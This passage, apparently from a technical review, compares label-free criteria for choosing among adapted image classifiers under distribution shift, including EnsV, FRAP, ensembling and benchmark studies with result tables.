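This example uses six images from three classes, with the true class in brackets. Each candidate assigns a probability of 0.8 to its predicted class and 0.1 to each of the other two. The candidates in this pool make errors independently.

| Candidate | 1 (A) | 2 (A) | 3 (B) | 4 (B) | 5 (C) | 6 (C) | Right | Matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
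| 1 | A | A | B | B | C | B | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | A | A | C | B | A | C | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | B | A | B | A | C | C | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | A | C | B | B | B | C | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | C | A | A | B | C | A | 3 | 3 |
| Reference | A | A | B | B | C | C | 6 | – |

At most two candidates are wrong on any image, so the reference is right on all six images and is more accurate than every member. Each candidate's score therefore equals its true accuracy, and EnsV picks candidate 1.

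Now suppose candidates 3, 4 and 5 have collapsed and give class A a probability of 0.98 and each other class 0.01 on every image.

| Candidate | 1 (A) | 2 (A) | 3 (B) | 4 (B) | 5 (C) | 6 (C) | Right | Matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | B | C | B | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | A | A | C | B | A | C | 4 | 3 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | A | A | A | A | A | A | 2 | 6 |
| Reference | A | A | A | A | A | A | 2 | – |

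The ranking is now exactly reversed, and EnsV picks a collapsed model. The guarantee still holds, since the ensemble's log loss is 1.06, below both the average candidate's 2.14 and a collapsed candidate's 3.08. But the model the user deploys has the highest log loss in the pool.

Averaging probabilities also gives overconfident models extra influence. If two candidates have collapsed to predicting class A and three are healthy, the reference assigns an image of class B to class A when even one healthy model makes the same mistake.

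### How EnsV did in experiments

Hu and colleagues tested EnsV on twelve domain adaptation methods, mostly with pools of seven candidates that differed in one hyperparameter. The table shows the target accuracy, in percent, of the model each criterion picked, averaged over methods and shifts. DomainNet-126 contains photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches in 126 classes.

| Target data and methods | Source validation | Entropy | Information maximisation | EnsV | Worst candidate | Best candidate |
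|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, six methods | 66.26 | 68.63 | 68.84 | 70.36 | 60.26 | 70.72 |
| VisDA, six methods | 71.04 | 72.17 | 74.32 | 76.73 | 58.36 | 78.54 |
| DomainNet-126, three methods | – | 64.55 | 65.44 | 67.73 | 59.43 | 68.29 |
| Office-Home with classes missing, two methods | 63.49 | 62.82 | 62.13 | 69.19 | 57.55 | 70.93 |
| Office-Home, SHOT | – | 67.21 | 67.21 | 71.88 | 67.21 | 72.05 |

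EnsV never picked the worst candidate in 172 selection tasks, whereas a random choice among seven candidates would pick it about one time in seven. In the 131 standard tasks, entropy picked the worst candidate 15 times and SND 33 times, so SND did worse than chance. In the 17 tasks with source-free methods, which are the closest to test-time adaptation, entropy and information maximisation each picked the worst candidate 16 times.

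A method can avoid the worst candidate and still have high regret. In one test, the targets included unknown classes, and the score combined accuracy on known classes with detection of unknown ones. On the shift from art to clip art, EnsV's pick scored 38.4, while the worst candidate scored 1.0 and the best scored 67.0.

These pools rarely resembled the one with three collapsed models, because most settings of a single hyperparameter worked tolerably well. Hu and colleagues tested a harder case, with 28 candidates that varied in two hyperparameters. They started with only the best candidate and added progressively worse ones, and EnsV's pick stayed above the median accuracy. They acknowledge that EnsV can fail when most candidates in the pool are poor.

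*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) provides an independent test on more varied pools. For each of twelve DomainNet-126 shifts, the pool held 200 candidates, with twenty snapshots from each of ten adaptation methods. The average regret was 2.0 points for EnsV, 2.4 for source validation, 4.4 for entropy and 17.5 for DEV. EnsV's advantage over source validation was small here, but the difference between them varied widely on other data. With models trained for iWildCam, regret was 0.9 points for EnsV and 9.8 for source validation, while on Camelyon17 it was 13.1 for EnsV and 4.3 for source validation.

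### Repairing the pool

Removing failed candidates before averaging is the obvious remedy for a bad reference, but it can leave a pool too small to rank. A user who knows that the target classes are roughly balanced can drop any candidate that puts nearly every input in one class. In the second pool, this leaves candidates 1 and 2, which disagree on images 3, 5 and 6. Their average probabilities tie on those images, so the reference can't separate the two candidates. Hu and colleagues mention this weakness of very small pools.

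Keeping the unadapted source model in the pool helps break such ties. Suppose it predicts A, B, B, A, C and C, which is right on four images. Ensembling it with candidates 1 and 2 produces a reference that is right on all six, and EnsV picks candidate 1. But if the user adds the source model without removing the collapsed models, the reference is still A on every image.

Partial failures are harder to spot, so another option is to weight the candidates. The Spectral Meta Learner, which *A predictive modeling approach for cell line-specific long-range regulatory interactions* applies to biological data, weights each model by its entry in the leading eigenvector of the predictions' covariance matrix. This eigenvector is the direction in which the predictions vary most together. If models make independent mistakes, their predictions vary together only because they follow the true label, so accurate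 models get larger weights. A model whose prediction never changes has zero covariance with the others and gets zero weight, which would fix the second pool. But models that share mistakes that vary across examples also vary together, and this method would give them larger weights too.

The number of near-identical candidates also affects the ensemble's vote. If a user saves fifty snapshots of one run and two of another, the first run gets twenty-five times as many votes. Giving each method the same total weight avoids this.

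### Letting several criteria nominate candidates

In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) build the reference from 1,350 candidates, which come from nine adaptation methods, each run at three adaptation strengths with fifty snapshots per run. They use each of thirteen selection criteria, including source validation, DEV, entropy, SND and MixVal, to pick one snapshot per method. The reference is the average prediction of these 117 picks, so a snapshot selected by several criteria counts several times. They then score every candidate by how well it matches the reference.

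The score is the match rate within each reference class, averaged over the classes. With two classes, a model that always predicts the same one scores 50 percent if the reference contains both. Under plain agreement, it would score 90 percent if the reference put 90 percent of the scans in that class.

Xiong and colleagues tested this on seven shifts between hospitals or datasets, five with brain scans for Alzheimer's disease and two with chest X-rays for pneumonia. The table gives the selected model's balanced accuracy, which is its average accuracy over the two classes.

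| How the user selects | Accuracy (%) | Gap to the oracle (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single criterion, a variant of DEV | 81.5 | 9.3 |
| Reference from all candidates, without nominations | 83.0 | 7.8 |
| Nominations from the whole pool, ignoring methods | 81.7 | 9.1 |
| Nominations within each method | 84.5 | 6.4 |
| Oracle selection | 90.8 | 0 |

Half of the three-point gain over the best single criterion came from agreement with a plain average of all the candidates, as in EnsV. Nominations added the other half, but only when each method was guaranteed a share of them. Xiong and colleagues suggest that without this guarantee, criteria tend to nominate models trained on similar objectives, which makes the reference less varied.

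The method had the highest accuracy on five of the seven shifts. Its results varied by about five points between data splits on most of the brain-scan shifts, so the ranking on any single shift is uncertain. All the tasks had two classes. The method also needs considerable computation, since a full pool takes 27 training runs and one run on brain scans took 6 to 15 hours. Four of the thirteen criteria also need labelled source data.

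### Taking part of the reference from another model

When a reference is used to rank candidates, the kind of mistakes it makes can matter more than the number. Random mistakes lower all the candidates' scores by similar amounts, while consistent mistakes favour the candidates that share them. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) applies this idea to a family of regression models. It trains the reference on source data that the candidates never see, and fits that data more closely than is best for prediction. This makes the reference noisier but less biased.

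Using a foundation model trained on other data is another way to get different mistakes. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose FRAP, which uses CLIP or a similar model, SigLIP, to estimate a classifier's accuracy.

1. CLIP compares each target image with the class names. Its raw similarity scores give almost equal probabilities to all classes, so the user rescales them with a single temperature, chosen to make CLIP's probabilities resemble the classifier's as closely as possible.
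2. The user averages the two predictions for each image, weighted by confidence. If the classifier's top probability is 0.9 and CLIP's is 0.6, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4.
3. The image's score is the sum over classes of the classifier's probability times the averaged probability.
4. As in average thresholded confidence, the user sets a threshold on labelled source data. The share of target images below it is the estimated target error.

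Li and colleagues averaged the estimation error over 18 groups of test data.

| Estimate | Estimation error (points) |
|---|---|
| CLIP's predictions used directly as labels | 10.32 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.45 |
| FRAP with random predictions in place of CLIP | 8.10 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.32 |
| Thresholded confidence optimal transport, the best rival | 6.72 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |

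FRAP's lead over the best rival is tiny. Much of the method's accuracy comes from the classifier's own confidence and the source threshold, since replacing CLIP with random predictions raised the error by only 1.6 points. The rescaling step is also questionable, because a fixed temperature with SigLIP gave an error of 5.65 points, lower than any figure in the table.

The averages combine very different results across datasets. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, FRAP with CLIP was off by 3.2 points and average thresholded confidence by 14.1. On handwritten digits, FRAP was off by 12.4 points and plain average confidence by 2.0. Li and colleagues link such weak results to the limits of the foundation model.

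FRAP has another problem as a selection criterion, because each candidate supplies part of its own reference. Suppose a collapsed candidate gives class A a probability of 0.98, while CLIP gives 0.7 to the true class, B, and 0.15 each to A and a third class. The reference gives A 0.63 and B 0.30, so its top class is still the collapsed model's prediction. Only a threshold reset on that candidate's own source predictions could reveal the failure, as with average thresholded confidence. It might be better to build one reference from CLIP and the whole pool, then score every candidate against it. Li and colleagues tested neither adapted models nor selection. If the candidates are adapted versions of CLIP, they may also share its mistakes.

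### Deploying the ensemble instead

When the reference beats every member, as in the first pool, the user would do better to deploy the reference. *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation* (Dinu, Holzleitner and colleagues, 2023) compared the two options on models from eleven domain adaptation methods. The table shows target accuracy in percent. "Weighted combination" is the paper's method.

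| Target data | Importance-weighted validation | Majority vote | Weighted combination | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 77.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| Sleep stages from brain activity | 70.0 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Activities from phone sensors (UCI-HAR) | 77.4 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| Activities from phones and watches (HHAR) | 74.6 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 78.4 |

The weighted combination beat oracle selection on three of the four datasets, which no selection criterion can do. Even a plain majority vote beat oracle selection on two.

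Dinu and colleagues choose weights $c_k$ so that $\sum_k c_k f_k$ has the lowest squared error on source data, reweighted to resemble the target. They compute

$$c = G^{-1}g,$$

where $G_{jk}$ is the average inner product of the predictions of models $j$ and $k$ on target inputs, and $g_k$ is the reweighted average inner product of model $k$'s predictions with the source labels. With enough data, the error beyond what is unavoidable is at most about twice that of the best possible combination. This guarantee assumes covariate shift and correct importance weights, and it covers squared error rather than accuracy. In their tests, more accurate models tended to get larger weights, and adding poor models did less harm than with the unweighted alternatives.

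The gain from an ensemble depends on how much its members disagree. Theisen and colleagues prove bounds for pools that satisfy a condition they call competence. Roughly, the correct side must narrowly win the vote on at least as many images as it narrowly loses. A majority vote is then at least as accurate as the average member, and the improvement is at most the average disagreement rate. If the candidates disagree on 4 percent of the inputs, voting improves on the average candidate by at most 4 points. The pool with three collapsed models violates the condition, and its reference is wrong on 67 percent of the images, compared with 50 percent for the average candidate.

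Candidates that start from one source model may disagree too little for an ensemble to help much. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore adapt several deliberately different versions of a model and average their predictions. They argue that many different updates can reach equally low entropy, so the data don't determine which one to use. They report gains over the best existing methods of 3 to 4 percent when the stream mixes several shifts and 2 to 3 percent when images arrive one at a time.

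An ensemble of twenty candidates takes twenty times the memory and computation of a single model, and on a stream every member has to keep adapting. A user who selects once can then drop the other nineteen, but one who selects again for every batch has to run all twenty anyway, so producing the ensemble's predictions adds almost no computation. Deploying the ensemble then makes sense if the candidates are similarly accurate and make different mistakes. If one candidate is far better than the rest, or a large group has failed in the same way, averaging lowers accuracy, and the user needs a selection criterion that doesn't depend on the majority.

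## Experiments that compare the criteria

Several research groups have compared many criteria on the same pools of candidates. Comparisons from 2022 to 2024 showed which criteria can fail badly and under what conditions. In the 2026 comparisons, which use medical images, label-free selection still falls well short of the oracle.

### Domain adaptation in 2022

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) covers methods that keep training on source labels while they adapt. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim ran ten such methods on 31 shifts, with 100 hyperparameter settings per method, and saved twenty snapshots of every run. They ran 19 of the shifts twice, with different feature layers, which brought the total to a million.

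The comparison covered eight criteria, including source accuracy, DEV, entropy, SND and the nuclear norm. Two others, ClassAMI and DEV-N, were new. ClassAMI is closely related to V-measure but corrects for chance matches between classes and clusters. DEV-N rescales the weights in DEV because DEV scores can otherwise grow without limit.

Because the user deploys only the top-ranked model, Musgrave and colleagues used a rank correlation that gives more weight to snapshots with a high score or a high true accuracy. On one Office-Home shift, entropy had an unweighted correlation of 0.85 but a weighted one of only 0.25, because snapshots with accuracies from 40 to 70 percent had nearly the same entropy.

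Source accuracy had the highest weighted correlation on Office-31 and Office-Home, while the nuclear norm did best on digits and DomainNet-126. SND did worst on all of them. The table shows the resulting accuracy on DomainNet-126, in percent, averaged over its twelve shifts and the five best-scoring runs on each shift. DANN and CDAN align source and target features, ATDOC trains on pseudo-labels, and MCC trains the model to confuse classes less often.

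| Adaptation method | Criterion | Selected models | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | ClassAMI | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| ATDOC | Nuclear norm | 54.5 | 55.2 |
| DANN | Source accuracy | 50.3 | 57.2 |
| CDAN | Source accuracy | 50.3 | 57.3 |
| No adaptation | – | 50.3 | – |

Selecting by source accuracy lost the whole benefit of DANN and CDAN because it ranked the unadapted model first, although it ordered most of the snapshots correctly. Plain source validation tends to be biased towards unchanged models in this way. On the digits, DANN could reach 92.2 percent, but selecting by source accuracy again gave the unadapted model, which reached 57.6 percent.

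ClassAMI failed on the digits, although it looks like the better choice from this table. With a method that trains on the nuclear norm, it selected models with 24.8 percent accuracy, less than half that of the unadapted model. The table also makes its pairings of method and criterion look somewhat better than they are, because Musgrave and colleagues used target labels to find the best criterion for each method.

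### From source labels to test-time adaptation

Ericsson and colleagues tested 15 criteria in 2023 and extended the comparison to two settings without source data. One was source-free adaptation, in which the method has all the target data in advance, and the other was episodic test-time adaptation. The table shows the average target accuracy of the selected models, in percent. Each column covers different adaptation methods, so only figures within a column are comparable.

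| Criterion | Source labels available, 21 shifts | Source-free, Office-Home | Test-time, CIFAR-10-C | Test-time, Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-measure | 66.3 | 61.3 | 60.9 | 32.5 |
| RankMe | 60.9 | 59.4 | 81.2 | 31.5 |
| Nuclear norm | 64.3 | 58.3 | 64.7 | 27.6 |
| Information maximisation | 64.5 | 57.2 | 65.5 | 28.3 |
| Entropy | 62.1 | 35.0 | 61.2 | 5.0 |
| SND | 34.5 | 56.8 | 66.7 | 37.4 |
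| Source accuracy | 65.6 | – | – | – |
| No adaptation | 63.5 | 56.5 | 70.6 | 57.0 |
| Oracle selection | 69.9 | 64.9 | 85.5 | 58.7 |

V-measure's rank correlation with true accuracy fell from 0.65 with source labels to 0.09 in the source-free setting and 0.13 at test time on CIFAR-10-C. None of the twelve criteria usable at test time had a useful correlation on CIFAR-10-C. Ten had correlations between -0.02 and 0.14. SND and the Davies–Bouldin index, a clustering score, were at about -0.55, so they tended to rank less accurate models higher.

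Even so, on CIFAR-10-C every criterion selected a TENT model with at least 76 percent accuracy, and most came within a percentage point of the oracle's 84.8. The candidates must have included many good ones, so a poor ranking did little harm. Poor rankings did more harm for SHOT. RankMe selected a model with 78.4 percent accuracy, but the other eleven criteria selected models with between 36.5 and 53.5 percent, all far below the unadapted model.

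In the test-time experiments on Office-Home, the unadapted model averaged 56.97 percent accuracy. Ericsson and colleagues included it in the pool of candidates, but all 24 combinations of adaptation method and selection criterion averaged lower. Four clustering scores used with TENT came closest, at 55.9 percent. Perfect selection would have reached only 57.2 percent with TENT and 60.2 percent with SHOT, so adapting with these methods could raise accuracy by at most about three points and could lower it by more than fifty.

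Part of the difficulty may come from scoring a model on the same inputs it has just adapted to. When Ericsson and colleagues had source labels, they selected better models with the best criteria if they computed the scores on held-out target inputs. At test time they had only the current batch, so they had to use it for both adaptation and scoring.

### Seven methods on continual streams

Cygert and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct comparison for continual adaptation, using CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C, DomainNet-126, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2. They tested TENT, EATA, SAR, a version of RMT without source replay, AdaContrast, MEMO and LAME. AdaContrast trains all the weights to give consistent predictions for altered images. MEMO adapts to one image at a time and resets after each. LAME adjusts only the model's outputs and has no settings to choose.

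Each method had eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, and SAR and EATA had eight more for their own parameters. Images arrived in batches of ten. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet-C. "Borrowed settings" are the best from another dataset, and the median is the accuracy of the middle candidate in the pool. The unadapted model scored 18.0.

| Method | Source accuracy | Borrowed settings | Entropy | Consistency | SND | Median | Oracle |
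|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 28.0 | 31.1 | 1.5 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 28.8 | 31.4 |
| EATA | 28.9 | 14.6 | 2.0 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 36.0 |
| SAR | 27.1 | 28.7 | 8.4 | 31.2 | 27.1 | 29.3 | 31.3 |
| AdaContrast | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 3.9 | 31.8 | 18.9 | 33.3 |
| MEMO | 24.2 | 23.9 | 22.6 | 24.4 | 23.4 | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| RMT without replay | 28.8 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 31.5 |

Selecting by source accuracy was the only approach here that beat the unadapted model by a wide margin for every method. It was much worse at finding the best candidate. For TENT, SAR and RMT it did slightly worse than taking the median candidate, and for EATA it scored 7 points below the oracle. Across the 30 combinations of method and dataset, it matched the oracle in four and did at least as well as the median in only 15.

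Scatter plots of EATA's candidates help explain this. Source accuracy clearly separated the collapsed models from the working ones, but it didn't rank the best working model first. Consistency came closer to picking the best candidate, but good and poor candidates had very similar scores, so a small error could lead to choosing a poor one. Entropy was useful only up to a point, beyond which lower entropy went with lower accuracy.

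Averaged over all 30 combinations, the regret was 1.7 points for source accuracy, 1.9 for borrowed settings, 3.6 for SND, 7.7 for consistency and 16.6 for entropy. The median candidate had a regret of 3.7 points, so selecting by consistency or entropy was worse on average than taking the median candidate.

The criteria failed mostly when they resembled the training objective. Entropy failed with TENT, EATA and SAR, which all minimise it, and consistency failed with AdaContrast. Cygert and colleagues therefore suggest using consistency for methods that minimise entropy, and SND for methods that train on consistency. On the standard streams, this usually selected a model within a few points of the oracle, but for EATA on ImageNet-C, consistency chose a model 12.6 points below the best.

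### How selection changes the ranking of methods

A method's rank depends on how the user chooses its settings. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets, in percent. Without adaptation, the average was 44.2.

| Method | Oracle | Source accuracy | Borrowed settings | Entropy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 51.20 | 51.15 | 50.54 | 48.81 | 20.71 |
| EATA | 50.94 | 47.34 | 46.21 | 13.45 | 46.72 |
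| SAR | 48.98 | 46.40 | 44.96 | 25.99 | 46.07 |
| MEMO | 48.86 | 48.42 | 48.52 | 47.28 | 47.74 |
| RMT without replay | 48.86 | 47.02 | 47.43 | 45.82 | 42.65 |
| TENT | 48.31 | 46.65 | 47.98 | 16.37 | 47.12 |

Under oracle selection, EATA is second and nearly 3 points ahead of TENT, but TENT is ahead under four of the five label-free criteria, including SND. Selecting by source accuracy instead shrinks EATA's gain over the unadapted model from 6.7 points to 3.1. Tuning both methods on target labels correctly shows EATA's potential, but someone who has to choose settings without labels might do better with TENT.

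The choice of criterion barely affects MEMO, because MEMO resets after each image and so can't accumulate damage. But MEMO is slow, taking 47 times as long as TENT on CIFAR-100-C. *Tempora* (2026) tested adaptation methods under time limits and found that their usual rankings didn't predict their rankings under those limits. A comparison of accuracy alone therefore leaves out running time, which matters on a live stream.

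### Streams ten times as long

Cygert and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-R streams ten times without resetting the models. The table shows the average selection regret, in points, on CIFAR-100-C for the five methods that carry their updates forward and have settings to tune.

| Criterion | Standard stream | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Borrowed settings | 3.3 | 13.8 |
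| Consistency | 8.5 | 18.1 |
| SND | 9.1 | 22.7 |
| Entropy | 29.1 | 34.1 |
| Median candidate | 5.4 | 21.0 |

The large rise for the median candidate means that many settings that worked on the standard stream made the model fail on the long one. Source accuracy remained a good criterion because the failed models also did poorly on source data. On ImageNet-R, its regret was about 3.3 points on both streams.

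Borrowed settings became unreliable on the long CIFAR-100-C stream. With TENT, they gave 28.68 percent accuracy, while selecting by source accuracy led to the same choice as the oracle and gave 60.36 percent. On the standard stream, the borrowed settings had come within a percentage point of the oracle. Cygert and colleagues had tuned them on a stream of ordinary length, and a learning rate that was safe there harmed the model over a stream ten times as long.

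SND also chose poorly for AdaContrast on the long ImageNet-R stream, where its selection reached 7.43 percent accuracy against the oracle's 36.81, although it had matched the oracle on the standard CIFAR-100-C stream. On the long CIFAR-100-C stream, no criterion could have made AdaContrast better than the unadapted model, because even its best setting reached only 49.5 percent, compared with 53.6 without adaptation.

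The choice can also change during a stream. For SAR on ImageNet-R, selecting by consistency gave the best settings early on, then worse ones, and the best again only after about 1,100 batches. A user who chose once, partway through, could have kept a worse model for the rest of the stream.

### One hundred target labels

To compare the criteria with supervised selection, Cygert and colleagues labelled 100 random target images and chose the candidate that did best on them. The chosen candidate came within one point of the oracle in 20 of the 30 combinations. The average regret was 0.7 points, less than half the regret from selecting by source accuracy.

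In two cases, the model selected using the labels was more than 2 points less accurate than the best one. On ImageNet-C, the selected EATA model had 32.25 percent accuracy, and the best had 35.98. On DomainNet-126, the selected AdaContrast model had 54.32 percent, and the best had 56.51. Selecting by source accuracy gave the best model in the DomainNet-126 case. Such misses are expected with so few images, since a model with a true accuracy of 35 percent has a standard error of 4.8 points when measured on 100 images.

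### Medical images in 2026

*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger evaluation by the group that proposed nominating models by several criteria. The group trained more than 80,000 models with ten domain adaptation methods and tested 13 selection criteria. The evaluation covered eleven shifts, which were between hospitals or datasets for brain scans and chest X-rays, and between two kinds of eye scan. Every task was a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, and the group scored models by balanced accuracy.

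Oracle selection reached 84.5 percent on average, close to the 87.5 percent of models trained on labelled target data. The best criterion for each shift reached 78.2 percent, about 6 points below the oracle. Users without target labels would lose at least this much, because Xiong and colleagues used those labels to find the best criterion for each shift, and it changed from shift to shift. On chest X-rays of adults and children, the loss was 6 to 11 points with each of four network architectures.

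On one pair of brain-scan datasets, the oracle selected a model with 93.2 percent accuracy. DEV-N selected one with 85.7 percent, source risk one with 84.4 percent, and entropy one with 50.0 percent, which is no better than guessing. The unadapted baseline had higher accuracy than the last three, at 88.2 percent, but it is also an oracle figure, because target labels were used to choose among snapshots of ordinary training. Choosing among those snapshots by DEV-N gave 80.9 percent, so adaptation gained almost 5 points when DEV-N selected both models.

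Xiong and colleagues argue that choosing between methods is the hardest part. On this pair of datasets, source risk had a rank correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy among snapshots from one method, and -0.04 among snapshots from all the methods together. The drop exaggerates the difference, because the second figure covers only the ten snapshots per method that source risk rated highest, and any score correlates less well with accuracy over such a narrow range. But a user would be choosing between those candidates, and most of the 13 criteria had weak or negative correlations in the same test. The result also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that each test-time method has its own line relating source and target accuracy.

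### Ensembling and small label budgets

The August evaluation tried two remedies. In the first, each criterion picked one snapshot from every method, and the researchers averaged the predictions of all these picks. In the second, they labelled 5 to 25 target brain scans, or 1 to 5 percent of the target images in the other datasets, and deployed the model that did best on them. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

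| Target data | Best criterion in hindsight | Ensemble | Smallest label budget | Largest label budget | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, five shifts | 85.2 | 87.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 92.5 |
| Chest X-rays, four shifts | 77.8 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 81.2 | 83.6 |
| Eye scans, two shifts | 61.4 | 64.8 | 59.7 | 63.5 | 66.5 |
| All eleven shifts | 78.2 | 78.0 | 74.8 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

The overall averages hide a difference between types of image. The ensemble beat even the largest label budget on all the brain and eye scans, but labels did better on all the chest X-rays. With only a few dozen brain scans to label, chance strongly affects which model ranks first. The chest X-ray datasets were larger, so the same percentage gave many more labels.

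The ensemble did poorly on chest X-rays because of one shift, from a COVID-19 dataset to one of general lung disease. It scored 55.1 percent there, while the best single criterion selected a model that scored 74.9 percent. Xiong and colleagues attribute the low score to poor models among those selected for the ensemble. Over the other ten shifts, the ensemble averaged 80.3 percent, almost 2 points more than the best criterion in hindsight.

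This failure also matters for selection by agreement. In their July paper, Xiong and colleagues used essentially the same ensemble as the reference for choosing a single candidate. Over seven of these shifts, the chosen model was on average 3.8 points more accurate than the one selected by source risk, or 2.3 points without the nominations. But the seven shifts did not include the one on which the ensemble failed, where it was right only 55 percent of the time and would be a poor reference. Agreement's advantage over source risk is therefore probably smaller across a wider range of shifts.

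### Segmentation models

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for example as part of a cell or as background. Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, ranked such models by consistency in a paper for the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision. They run a model on an image, run it again with noise added to the image or with dropout, and compute

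$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{pixels whose label changed}}{\text{pixels marked as object in either run}}.$$

Suppose a model first marks 100 pixels as belonging to an object. With noise, it marks 90 of these and 20 new ones. The two runs mark 120 pixels between them and differ on 30, so the consistency is 0.75. This measure leaves out pixels that are background in both runs, because they make up most of many biomedical images and would push every score towards 1.

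Each criterion was scored by its Kendall rank correlation with true performance, averaged over four target datasets for each task. With added noise, consistency scored 0.71 for 15 models that find mitochondria and 0.69 for seven that find cell nuclei. With dropout, it scored 0.69 and 0.71, respectively. The nuclear norm, which worked very well for ordinary classifiers in the tests by Deng and colleagues, scored only 0.17 and 0.09.

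Those models were not adapted to the target, so Talks and colleagues also ranked twelve models after adaptation. They used two adaptation methods. One recomputes the normalisation statistics, and the other, Mean Teacher, trains a model to match the predictions of a slowly changing copy of itself. They used a version of consistency that also takes confidence into account and compared it with Transfer Score, which combines the balance of the classifier's weights with how well the features separate the classes.

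| Target data | Consistency, recomputed statistics | Transfer Score, recomputed statistics | Consistency, Mean Teacher | Transfer Score, Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPFL | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Hmito | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Rmito | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| VNC | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Consistency beat Transfer Score in every case, but it was weak on VNC, a set of images of fly nervous tissue. Some models there reliably marked the wrong structures as mitochondria, and those errors persisted under the noise. The correlation was lower still after Mean Teacher, which trains on consistency and so reinforced the mistake. Collapsed models that marked everything as object or everything as background also got high consistency scores.

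In these experiments, Talks and colleagues never saw an accurate model with low consistency. A low score may therefore be a good reason to discard a segmentation model, but a high score is weak evidence that the model is accurate. Consistency may be less reliable on other medical data. According to *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, both entropy and consistency fluctuate too much between medical centres to be stable guides for choosing hyperparameters.

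### Why the studies disagree

Source accuracy was among the best criteria on Office-Home, lost the entire benefit of adaptation on DomainNet-126, and was the safest choice on continual streams. Differences in the pools of candidate models explain much of this variation. Musgrave and colleagues included the unadapted model, which tends to have high source accuracy. Cygert and colleagues evidently left it out, since on DomainNet-126 the oracle's choice for five of their six tunable methods was less accurate than the unadapted model. If they had included it, selecting by source accuracy might often have returned the unadapted model, which would have been the right choice for those five methods on DomainNet-126 but the wrong one on ImageNet-C.

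Leaving out the unadapted model makes a test easier to interpret but less like a user's real decision. Not adapting was the best of five options in 339 of the 675 CIFAR-100-C conditions that Jhawar and Wang tested.

The number of collapsed candidates matters just as much, and it depends on details that have nothing to do with the criterion. Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C runs with larger batches. Selecting TENT's settings by entropy gave these accuracies, in percent:

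| Batch size | Entropy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 60.2 |
| 32 | 25.9 | 65.6 |
| 64 | 57.9 | 66.9 |
| 128 | 66.1 | 67.6 |

With larger batches, TENT makes fewer, less noisy updates over the same stream, so fewer settings lead to collapse. A study that used batches of 128 would have found entropy nearly as good as the oracle. Resetting after every batch has a similar effect when a single update does little harm, which probably explains why entropy did well with TENT on CIFAR-10-C in the tests by Ericsson and colleagues.

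Other conflicts arise because studies report different measures. On the brain-scan pair described above, ClassAMI had a higher rank correlation than information maximisation, 0.24 against 0.16, but the model it selected was 2.2 points less accurate.

Finally, the studies did not test the same criteria. This table shows which of them covered the two main families in this comparison.

| Study | Setting | Source accuracy | Agreement between candidates |
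|---|---|---|---|
| Musgrave and colleagues (2022) | Domain adaptation | yes | no |
| Ericsson and colleagues (2023) | Episodic test-time adaptation | no | no |
| Cygert and colleagues (2024) | Continual test-time adaptation | yes | no |
| Xiong and colleagues (July 2026) | Domain adaptation | yes | yes |
| Xiong and colleagues (August 2026) | Domain adaptation | yes | only as an ensemble to deploy |

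Musgrave and colleagues left out proxy risk, a forerunner of the disagreement critic, because it requires training a new model for every snapshot. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* compared EnsV with source validation but, like Musgrave and colleagues, studied domain adaptation. For continual test-time adaptation, Kim and colleagues compared source accuracy with information maximisation and MixVal, and Lee and colleagues tested AETTA as an accuracy estimate. None of these studies used agreement to choose hyperparameters on a continual stream.

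The results from Cygert and colleagues suggest that EnsV would have trouble on the long CIFAR-100-C stream. TENT's median candidate had 13.9 percent accuracy there, so about half the pool had failed. Unless the user removed these overconfident failures first, EnsV's reference would probably have resembled them more than the few settings that still worked.

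## How the criteria hold up as shifts grow and streams lengthen

On the corruption benchmarks, larger shifts from the source images often come with larger accuracy losses and a harder choice among candidates, because higher levels corrupt the images more and usually cause more mistakes. On other data, one of these can increase without the others, so measuring the shift doesn't tell a user how much accuracy the model has lost or how hard it will be to pick a good candidate. Long streams make the choice even harder.

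### Adaptation at five levels of corruption

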